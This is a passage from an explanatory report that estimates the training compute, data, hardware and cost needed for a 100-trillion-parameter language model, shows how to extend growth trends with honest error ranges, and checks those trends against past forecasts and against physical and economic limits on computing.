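Hoffmann and colleagues' own projections stop at 10 trillion parameters, which they estimate would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A hundred times that is 1.3 × 10³⁰, which agrees well.

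A developer determined to reach 100 trillion parameters could train on a tenth as many tokens, which would take a tenth as much computing, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But a model with 32 trillion parameters, trained with the same amount of computing, would predict text better and cost a third as much to run.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same rule, that is enough for a dense model with 2 trillion parameters. The 100-trillion-parameter model needs 2,400 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The time needed to close the gap is:

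years = ln 2,400 / ln 5 ≈ 4.8

If training compute grows sixfold a year, reaching the required level takes 4.3 years, and at fourfold growth it takes 5.6. Fivefold growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would reach it in the spring of 2030. But that trend would also have produced a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and no developer is known to have completed a run that large. If fivefold growth instead starts from Grok 4's level in December 2026, the date moves to the autumn of 2031.

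The trend has predicted later models reasonably well. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected training compute forward at four- to fivefold growth a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates actually used 2 × 10²⁵. Extending the check to Grok 4 gives growth of about 4.3-fold a year. The starting point matters, because the same analysis found that the training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. Much of that growth was catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and growth at the frontier slowed around the time of GPT-3.

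Growth could slow again, because developers can't extend their training runs indefinitely. Longer training accounted for about a third of the increase since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Without that third, fivefold growth would become 2.9-fold, and the gap would take more than seven years to close.

Developers may also have less reason to keep scaling. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that training compute predicts the pace of progress less well than outsiders expect. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the algorithm research.

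### If the model uses 3% of its parameters

At DeepSeek V4-Pro's ratio of about 3%, a model with 100 trillion parameters has 3 trillion active ones. If 20 tokens per active parameter is still the right number, it needs:

- training tokens = 20 × 3 × 10¹² = 6 × 10¹³, or 60 trillion
- training compute = 6 × 3 × 10¹² × 6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about a thousandth of the compute for the dense case, because the active parameters and the tokens are each 33 times fewer. It is about twice Grok 4's training compute, an increase that would take six months if compute grew fivefold a year.

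Two recent papers support using active parameters in the rule. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses them in a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommends increasing data and active parameters together.

Using only 3% of the parameters is also reasonable in theory. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon found that for a fixed number of FLOP, loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their range, which left 98.5% of parameters unused for each token. In practice, the time needed to move tokens between experts on different chips limits how sparse a model can be. On four servers with NVIDIA's B200 chips, models with more than 96% of their parameters unused couldn't finish the planned training in five days. With that time limit, a less sparse model had a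 loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one, so it gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. The sparsity limit would be different on a larger cluster. The researchers fitted their law to models with at most 79 billion parameters, so applying it to 100 trillion is a very long extrapolation.

The weakest assumption is that training takes 20 tokens per active parameter. Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI hardware and model sizes on LessWrong, cites experiments from January 2025 in which sparse models needed more text. The best number of tokens per active parameter was three times the dense figure for models that use an eighth of their parameters, and six times for models that use a thirtieth. Nesov starts from 40 for a dense model, which gives 120 and 240 for the sparse ones. At 240, the 3% model would need 720 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 12 times the simple estimate.

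Nesov has since become less sure of these ratios. In the thread that backslashN started about Anthropic's disclosure, he lowered his figure for models that use an eighth of their parameters from 120 to 60 tokens per active parameter. Halving the ratio for the 3% model too would give 120.

| Model with 100 trillion parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Years of fivefold growth beyond Grok 4 |
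|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, higher ratio | 100 trillion | 40 | 4,000 trillion | 2.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 |
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 100 trillion | 20 | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 4.8 |
| One eighth active | 12.5 trillion | 120 | 1,500 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 3.4 |
| 3% active, Nesov's first ratio | 3 trillion | 240 | 720 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 |
| 3% active, half that ratio | 3 trillion | 120 | 360 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 |
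| 3% active, Chinchilla's ratio | 3 trillion | 20 | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.5 |

The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it would take about 64 years to train the dense model at Chinchilla's ratio. Training the model with 3% of its parameters active would take three weeks at Chinchilla's ratio and about eight months at 240 tokens per active parameter.

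Even 360 trillion tokens is 9 to 10 times the 36 to 40 trillion that *Slowdown After 2028* gives for two of the largest disclosed datasets. Developers can reuse text, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new text. The models it tested had at most 1 billion active parameters, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be at 3 trillion.

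A sparse model of 100 trillion parameters is also much less capable than a dense one of the same size. Nesov estimates that a model using a thirtieth of its parameters performs as well as a dense model trained with about six times as much computing. On that basis, the 3% model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would predict text about as well as a dense model with 18 trillion parameters.

### Storing and running it

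At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 100 trillion parameters fill 50 terabytes. NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes 174 of these chips. Sparsity doesn't reduce this number. Training takes far more memory. At the 20 bytes per parameter that Cerebras allowed for its 120-trillion-parameter design, training would need the memory of about 7,000 GB300s.

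Running the model also takes memory for each user's conversation, since the chips store a set of numbers for every token so far. If these numbers take up half the memory, serving the model takes about 350 chips, or five racks of 72.

Speed is a harder problem, because the chips have to read almost the whole model from memory at every step. A sparse model uses few of its parameters for any one user, but a company serves many users at once, and together they need nearly all the experts. According to Nesov, a GB300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Links between racks are slower than links within one, so he assumes that the racks work in turn, each handling some of the model's layers. Five racks, each half full of parameters, then take 90 milliseconds to read the parameters and another 18 to read the stored conversations. Each user then gets about nine tokens per second, or 28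 if the system drafts several tokens at a time.

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second with such drafting and calculates the largest model that could meet it on each generation of hardware:

| Year | NVIDIA hardware | Largest model at 80 tokens per second (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 servers | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 racks | 27 trillion |
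| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | Rubin racks | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra racks | 442 trillion |

These are upper limits that ignore delays in the network, and the last two rows depend on NVIDIA's plans. Google's chips may be less restrictive. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, each TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes of memory and a connected group contains 9,216 of them. Such a group could hold 35 copies of the model.

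Sparsity matters much more for the cost of arithmetic. On a chip that costs $3 an hour and does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, reading a million tokens of input costs about $560 with the dense model and $17 with the 3% model.

Writing tokens costs more than reading them. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that a version of GPT-4 scaled up to around 100 trillion parameters could run on the hardware of the time at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. At the estimated speeds, the larger model would take 14 to 28 hours to write a million tokens, so continuous output would cost $108 to $216 an hour. This is why Erdil compared the cost to hiring a person.

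### Why developers often choose smaller models

A developer who expects many users has a reason to build a smaller model than Chinchilla's ratio would give. Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Processing 20 trillion tokens for its users takes another 4 × 10²⁴. If a model half the size can match it after training on three times as much text, training rises to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but use falls to 2 × 10²⁴, so the total drops from 5.2 to 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, is an extreme example. The saving matters more when computing is scarce, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

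Developers can also use more computing when the model answers. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, the cost and speed of each token matter more. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. A company with a fixed budget for each question can therefore choose between a short answer from a large model and a long one from a smaller model.

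Erdil thought these pressures explained why leading models had become smaller after GPT-4. If models had kept growing at the rate seen from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest would have had almost 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. But he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. His evidence was mostly indirect. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of the price. Open-weight models with 70 to 123 billion parameters had also overtaken the original GPT-4 on benchmarks. He warned that his estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then it would be far smaller than GPT-4.

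Besides the demand for cheap answers and the value of longer reasoning, Erdil credited the Chinchilla result, distillation from larger models, and training text written by AI, which lets developers put more resources into data without making the model larger. Nesov's table suggests that server limits were another cause. He calculates that the best use of 2024's training compute would have been a model with about 4.2 trillion parameters, several times more than that year's servers could run at a good speed.

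Altman had expected something like this. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, in April 2023 he compared the competition over parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

### The return to larger models

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once and better hardware makes larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He also speculated that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and long reasoning would beat models with 100 trillion, because few customers could pay for the larger ones.

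Model sizes since then fit Erdil's forecast well. Kimi K3 and the models that xAI was training in 2026 have between 2 and 10 trillion parameters, which is a clear return to growth but within the range he favoured. Tenfold growth from the 3 trillion parameters inferred for Grok 3 would mean 30 trillion by early 2028.

Erdil's cost argument is weaker now because recent models are much sparser than GPT-4. Nesov forecast a model with 240 trillion total and 7.9 trillion active parameters for 2028, and thought it might sell for about $165 per million output tokens. That is about an eighteenth of Erdil's $3,000 figure, which was for a model less than half as large. At such a price, a company could sell a 100-trillion-parameter model to many more customers than Erdil imagined.

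It is less certain whether anyone will have trained one by then. Nesov's forecast assumed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute in 2028. After Anthropic's disclosure, he cut his estimate for the company's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to a quarter of that. Applying the same cut to the 2028 figure, and assuming 120 tokens per active parameter, gives a model with about 80 trillion parameters. By his method, a model of 100 trillion parameters would therefore be near the limit of what a leading developer could train in 2028. The method also assumes that the developer would want the largest model it could build.

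Anthropic's recent choices are evidence against that assumption. Even for 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models used, the best size is about 4 trillion parameters, with 60 training tokens per active parameter and one in eight parameters active.

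## How to extend a trend line and state its error

A growth rate describes the past. Using one to predict when models will reach 100 trillion parameters, or how cheap computing will be in ten years, assumes that the growth will continue. Such a prediction needs a wider error range than the interval that researchers publish with the growth rate.

### Fitting a straight line to logarithms

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a curve that gets steeper on an ordinary chart. Its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so plotting the logarithm gives a straight line.

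Suppose a dollar buys 100 units of computing in the first year, then 160, 200 and 340 in the next three. The natural logarithms are 4.61, 5.08, 5.30 and 5.83. The usual method, least squares, fits the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. The line's slope is 0.39 a year, and e^0.39 is 1.48, so computing per dollar grew by about 48% a year.

The same method gives an interval for the slope. The standard calculation assumes that there is one true line and that each year's figure differs from it by an independent random amount. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than the line implies, the model's expected price for next year is still on the line. Real deviations last longer, because next year's price usually starts from this year's. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in the slope of the past trend and leaves out anything that will raise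 or lower the price between now and the forecast date.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which such disturbances last. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

log price this year = log price last year + drift + shock

After ten years, the log price has changed by ten times the yearly drift plus the sum of ten yearly shocks. Some of the shocks cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of time and takes four times as many years to double.

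The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from past data. A mistake there repeats every year, so its effect grows in direct proportion to the length of the forecast. Putting the two together gives Farmer and Lafond's formula:

mean squared error of the log forecast = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, which measures their typical size. The forecaster uses *m* yearly changes to forecast *τ* years ahead. Inside the last bracket, the *τ* term accounts for the shocks and *τ*²/*m* accounts for the error in the drift. The fraction before the bracket corrects for estimating *K* from the same few data.

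With *K* at 0.2 and ten yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 1.3 one year ahead and 2.8 ten years ahead. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, the error in the drift is larger.

In this model, the best estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last figures, because the figures in between cancel out. The example above grew 3.4-fold in three years, or 50% a year. The choice between this method and a fitted line matters more for Epoch AI's chip data, where the first and last quarters give 40% a year and the fitted line gives 49%.

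### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting costs that were already known. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels and milk. From each possible year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

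The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year often following another, so they cancel out less. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring shocks and chose its strength to match the errors. That choice partly guaranteed the match in overall size, but it did not guarantee that a single value would work across almost the whole 20 years, as it did.

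Forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most tested in the main comparison. This is evidence against fitting a line only to the latest and fastest years.

One forecast for solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, used 33 yearly price changes and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. A probability like this is more useful than a single predicted price because a buyer can weigh the risk.

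The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost was falling, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. This excluded nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone choosing a promising technology today can't exclude the ones that will later fail. The test also covered mostly chemicals, and only four of the 53 technologies were hardware.

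### Time or production

Extending a trend by date assumes that progress depends on time. This is the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. An older rule, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, links cost to experience, measured by the total number of units ever made:

- Moore's law: cost = *B* × e^(−*r* × *t*), where *t* is time in years
- Wright's law: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production

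The forecaster fits the constants *B*, *r* and *w* to the data. If *w* is 0.32, for example, every doubling of cumulative production makes a unit 20% cheaper, whether the doubling takes one year or ten.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, also made forecasts from past dates, testing these two laws and four others on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though slightly worse at long range. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

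The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every year, a fixed saving per doubling is also a fixed saving per year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

The small advantage of Wright's law is hard to use in practice. Nagy and colleagues scored its cost forecasts at a given level of production, but a real forecaster has to predict production first.

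Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative production of AI chips doubles every year while computing per dollar grows 49% a year. If production growth then slows so that each doubling takes two years, Moore's law still forecasts a 54-fold gain over ten years, but Wright's law forecasts only about a sevenfold gain (1.49⁵), because production doubles five times instead of ten. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a pace that can't last long, so the two forecasts could soon diverge. Past data can't show which law would forecast better in that case, because production rarely fell in the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied.

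### Ten more years of cheaper computing

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of AI computing per dollar is 36% to 66% a year. Over ten years that compounds to:

- at 36% a year: 1.36¹⁰ ≈ 22-fold
- at 49% a year: 1.49¹⁰ ≈ 54-fold
- at 66% a year: 1.66¹⁰ ≈ 159-fold
- if the price halves every year: 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold

These figures, which make annual halving look impossible, include only the uncertainty in the slope. To add the random-walk error, a forecaster needs a value for *K*, but Epoch AI's three years of data are too few to estimate it reliably. For older hardware, Farmer and Lafond estimated *K* at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives 0.32 for a technology that improves by 49% a year. As a rough check, the last two yearly gains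 in Epoch AI's data, 23% and 91%, have a standard deviation of 0.31 in logarithms.

The length of the record matters as well. The comparison of NVIDIA's P100 and GB300 spans nine years, so *m* can be 9. The small-sample correction drops out because *K* comes from other technologies:

- mean squared error = 0.32² × (10 + 100/9) ≈ 2.16
- typical error = √2.16 ≈ 1.47
- 90% range = 54 divided or multiplied by e^(1.645 × 1.47), which is about 11

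| What the range includes | 90% range after ten years | Chance of at least a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interval for the slope | 22- to 159-fold | under one in a million |
| The same, plus future shocks | 8- to 375-fold | 0.6% |
| Farmer and Lafond's formula with nine years of data | 5- to 600-fold | 2% |
| The same, with shocks that come in runs | 2- to 1,300-fold | 7% |

Annual halving for ten years is still unlikely, but no longer absurd. The last row's chance falls to 2% with the transistor value for *K* and rises to 10% with the DRAM value. A confident prediction of a 1,000-fold gain is therefore probably wrong, and the data are too imprecise to justify a confident prediction of a 50-fold gain.

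The last range may be too wide for AI chips. Studies of GPUs since 2006 have found fairly steady average growth, between about 33% and 49% a year. But using 40% a year, the estimate from Epoch AI's first and last quarters, would lower the central forecast from 54-fold to 29-fold. The calculation also extends the past trend without allowing for known physical or economic limits.

### When models would reach 100 trillion parameters

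Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. If the largest models grow from there by a constant factor each year, the wait for 100 trillion is:

years = ln(100/2.8) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Yearly doubling gives 5.2 years, or autumn 2031. The other rows in this table use the average growth rate from an earlier model to Kimi K3.

| Starting point | Growth factor per year | Year of the first 100-trillion-parameter model |
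|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 3.5 | 2029 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 2.5 | 2030 |
| None, yearly doubling assumed | 2.0 | 2031 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1.57 | 2034 |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | 1.11 | 2061 |
| M6-10T (October 2021) | below 1 | never |

Starting the trend line from GPT-3 instead of the Switch Transformer changes the forecast date by 27 years, although the models came out only eight months apart. The Switch Transformer had nine times as many parameters, so a line that starts from it shows much slower growth. A growth rate calculated from two models depends entirely on their sizes, so anything unusual about the first model's size affects the forecast. If GPT-3 had been three times as large, its row would give 2039.

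Slow growth makes the problem worse, because the wait is the remaining distance divided by the growth rate. Cutting growth from 100% to 90% a year delays the result by about five months, while the same ten-point cut from 11% to 1% delays it by more than three centuries.

Both starting points bias the growth rate. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, while Kimi K3 uses a small share, so part of the growth between them came from a change of design that developers can make only once. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model like K3, which makes the comparison fairer, but it was far above the trend when it was released. DeepSeek V3 is similar in design to K3 and closer to the trend, but it is only 19 months older. A forecast based on those 19 months covers a period more than twice as long, so most of its error comes from error in the growth rate.

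A forecaster can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient starting point by deciding which models to include before calculating anything, then fitting all of them. For parameter counts, there are too few comparable models for a formal interval to mean much. The early 2030s are a reasonable central guess, but the spread of dates in the table shows the error better than a range around any one date.

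### Forecasts old enough to score

Several predictions about AI's growth have now reached their target dates. In 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the computing used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which became one of the best-known trends. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether that pace could continue.

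| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, if extended: training compute doubles every 3.4 months | 2018 | About 900 times too high by July 2025 |
| NVIDIA: models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023 | April 2021 | Wrong |
| Lohn and Musser: OpenAI's trend breaks within two to three years at the latest | January 2022 | Right |
| *The AI power paradox*: tens of trillions of parameters in "the next couple of years" | August 2023 | No known model by August 2025 |
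| *The AI power paradox*: more than 100 trillion "viable within five years" | August 2023 | Due in August 2028 |

Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser estimated what this trend would cost using Google's advertised rates for renting AI chips. At those rates, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more accurate. Training the largest model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would have cost more than the Apollo programme did in its peak year, scaled to today's economy, and by June 2026 more than US GDP.

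Cheaper computing delays these dates only slightly when growth is that fast. When Lohn and Musser assumed that computing per dollar doubles every two years, the last date moved only to May 2027. Even if the price had halved every year, the date would have moved only to about spring 2028. They also calculated that by the end of 2025, one model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

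The trend was already weakening when they wrote. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing that the line implied for the largest model at the time. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the line implied about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Six years of rapid growth predicted the next seven poorly, partly because developers had started with small budgets that were easy to multiply.

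NVIDIA's forecast used an even shorter record. Its slide shows seven language models, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters in 2018, to GPT-3 in 2020, and extends the line to 100 trillion. Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021) shows that Huang also expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022. Alibaba's M6-10T fulfilled that part of the forecast, at least nominally.

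Huang's speech gave a reason to doubt the larger number. He said that a model with one trillion parameters would take three to four months to train on Selene, NVIDIA's supercomputer and then the fifth-fastest in the world. A model 100 times larger, trained on the same amount of text, would have taken 25 to 33 years on Selene. Working out the resources a trend requires is often a quicker way to check it than a statistical test.

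A model of 100 trillion parameters looked more affordable then than it does now. Lohn and Musser used a formula that OpenAI had published in 2020 to estimate that training one would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year and cost over $2 billion. That is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used. The Chinchilla result of 2022 overturned the formula's assumption that large models need relatively little text, and the estimate for a model that uses all its parameters rose to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, almost 3,000 times as much. No interval around the old formula would have included the new estimate, because the error was in the formula itself.

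For Bremmer and Suleyman's second forecast to come true, models would have to grow 5.6-fold a year from Kimi K3's size, more than twice the recent pace of Chinese open-weight models. At the recent pace, the largest of those models would have about 18 trillion parameters in August 2028. If the starting point is xAI's unfinished 10-trillion-parameter model, the forecast requires fourfold growth a year from December 2026. A single unusually large and sparse model could still fulfil the forecast, because model size grows in jumps.

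### Growth that outlasted predictions of a slowdown

The failed forecasts were about particular rates and sizes. Training compute kept growing, by about fivefold a year since 2020. It rose roughly 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Lohn and Musser correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop, but they also expected future progress to rely on "more modest increases in compute". Fivefold a year is modest compared with 11.5-fold, but it is still a large increase.

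Suleyman (2026), who leads AI work at Microsoft, argues in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* that growth will continue. He writes that training compute rose from 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep learning models in 2010 to over 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. That trillion-fold increase averages 6.3-fold a year over 15 years, a much longer record than the one behind OpenAI's trend. Sceptics point to the slowing of Moore's law, a lack of data or limits on energy. He replies that they look at one cause at a time, while growth comes from several causes whose effects multiply.

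His example is a standard test of how long computers take to train BERT, an older language model. In 2020, eight of NVIDIA's V100 chips took 167 minutes. About five years later, eight GB200s took 3.4 minutes, nearly 50 times faster. The gain came from faster arithmetic, faster memory, better links between chips and the use of less precise numbers. Developers can also connect far more than eight chips. A slowdown in one of these areas need not stop total computing power from growing, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend Moore's law alone.

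The argument is weaker as a guarantee that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year. The leading NVIDIA chips that Suleyman lists became about seven times faster between 2020 and 2024, or 64% a year. At that rate, more chips, longer training runs and better use of the hardware must together supply another threefold increase each year. Much of that costs money, and improving a chip doesn't automatically bring it about. The latest evidence is also weaker than the long record, since no known training run has kept up with fivefold annual growth starting from Grok 4.

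Suleyman predicts another 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028, but gives no error range. From April 2026, that requires nearly 13-fold growth a year. If "effective" includes better algorithms, his prediction is close to current trends. The research he cites estimates algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year. Multiplied by fivefold annual growth in training compute, this comes to 14-fold a year, or about 1,300-fold by the end of 2028. If training compute grew only threefold a year, the total increase would be about 330-fold.

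This forecast will be harder to check than a parameter count because nobody can measure effective compute directly. Using the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress would make the forecast for the same period eight times larger, so a fair test would have to specify the estimate and the starting model now.

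## Checking the trends against physical and economic limits

Computing could stop getting cheaper if engineers run out of ways to improve chips or if suppliers charge more for them. Models could stop growing if no developer can get enough electricity, chips, text or money. Physics makes some of these limits permanent, while others are shortages that new factories can end within a few years.

### Transistors are no longer getting much cheaper

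A chip computes with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. For decades, making them smaller let manufacturers fit more of them on a wafer, the disc of silicon that they cut into chips, and reduced the power each transistor used. The power savings, known as Dennard scaling, mostly ended in the mid-2000s, when current began to leak through parts only a few atoms thick. Fitting more transistors on a wafer still saves money, but only if the wafer's price rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it.

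TSMC, the Taiwanese company that earns about 73% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, charges at least $30,000 for a wafer made with its 2nm process, as 董 reported in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. A 3nm wafer is the cheaper option, and the 2nm price is 10% to 20% higher. To halve the cost per transistor, a 2nm wafer would have to hold 2.2 to 2.4 times as many transistors as a 3nm wafer. If it holds only 15% more, the cost per transistor hardly changes.

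Wafers from existing processes are getting more expensive too. According to the same article, TSMC raised some 3nm prices by up to 15% for the second half of 2026, and Samsung raised its 4nm and 5nm prices by 10% to 15% in July. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reported plans for another 5% to 10% on advanced processes in 2027, plus a premium of 10% to 15% for customers who want more than they first ordered. By November, Taiwanese chip designers had started receiving notices of price increases, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put the possible rise at 20%. These are press reports about negotiations, but they agree that prices are rising.

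The direct effect on AI chips is small. Suppose a $30,000 wafer yields 30 working chips that each sell for $26,000, the price of an H100. The silicon costs $1,000 per chip, so a 20% increase in that cost adds $200, less than 1% of the selling price. Designers can also get more computing from the same number of transistors, as they did with tensor cores. Expensive transistors are therefore a reason to expect slower progress, but we can't use them to predict when it will stop.

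### Shorter numbers can shrink only twice more

Each halving of a number's length has sped up computation by a smaller factor than the one before. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, computation was on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 to 8 bits therefore increased speed by a factor of 1.6, and going from 8 to 4 bits by a factor of 1.4.

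A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number only two. Going from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1 would roughly double a chip's speed if each step made it 1.4 times faster. Even if each step doubled the speed, the total gain would be only a factor of four. Chipmakers went from 32 bits to 4 in about a decade, so this source of cheaper computing will probably run out around 2030. Training may benefit a little longer than inference because it moved to short numbers later.

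If the gains from shorter numbers ended, the computing that buyers get per dollar would grow more slowly. It has been growing faster than the 49% a year that Epoch AI found, a rate that would be unaffected because it already excludes these gains. Shorter numbers also let a model fit in less memory, and developers would get no further savings of that kind.

### Energy

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

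minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum.

Engineers can't close most of that gap with present technology. One operation erases many bits, the chip also uses energy to send signals along its wires, and a transistor working near the minimum would make constant errors. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a more practical 2023 estimate by Ho and colleagues that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement. The energy efficiency of AI chips has grown about 28% a year since 2010. At that rate, a 50-fold gain would take 16 years, so chips would reach the limit in about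 2039 or later. Practical problems could slow progress sooner, as they did when Dennard scaling ended.

Electricity affects the price of computing long before that. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use up to 1,700 watts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself costs $1.48 an hour over a two-year life. Because chips per FLOP get cheaper faster than they become energy-efficient, electricity makes up a growing share of the total:

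| Growth in computing per dollar of chips | Fall in chip cost after ten years | Fall in electricity cost | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 54-fold | 12-fold | 41-fold |
| 100% a year (price halves every year) | 1,024-fold | 12-fold | 116-fold |

Even if chip prices halved every year for a decade, the cost of a FLOP would fall only about 116-fold unless energy efficiency improved faster than it has. Energy costs are a stronger objection to the popular claim than any limit on transistors, although cheaper electricity would weaken that objection.

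### Suppliers' margins

Competition could also make chips cheaper by cutting sellers' profit margins, though this saving, like the one from AI companies' margins, can happen only once. Google's chips give a rough idea of how much buyers could gain. At the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, the TPU v6e provides 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025. If margins accounted for the whole gap, which is a generous assumption, removing them would equal 2.4 years of progress at 49% a year. Large buyers are already trying to capture some of this saving by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

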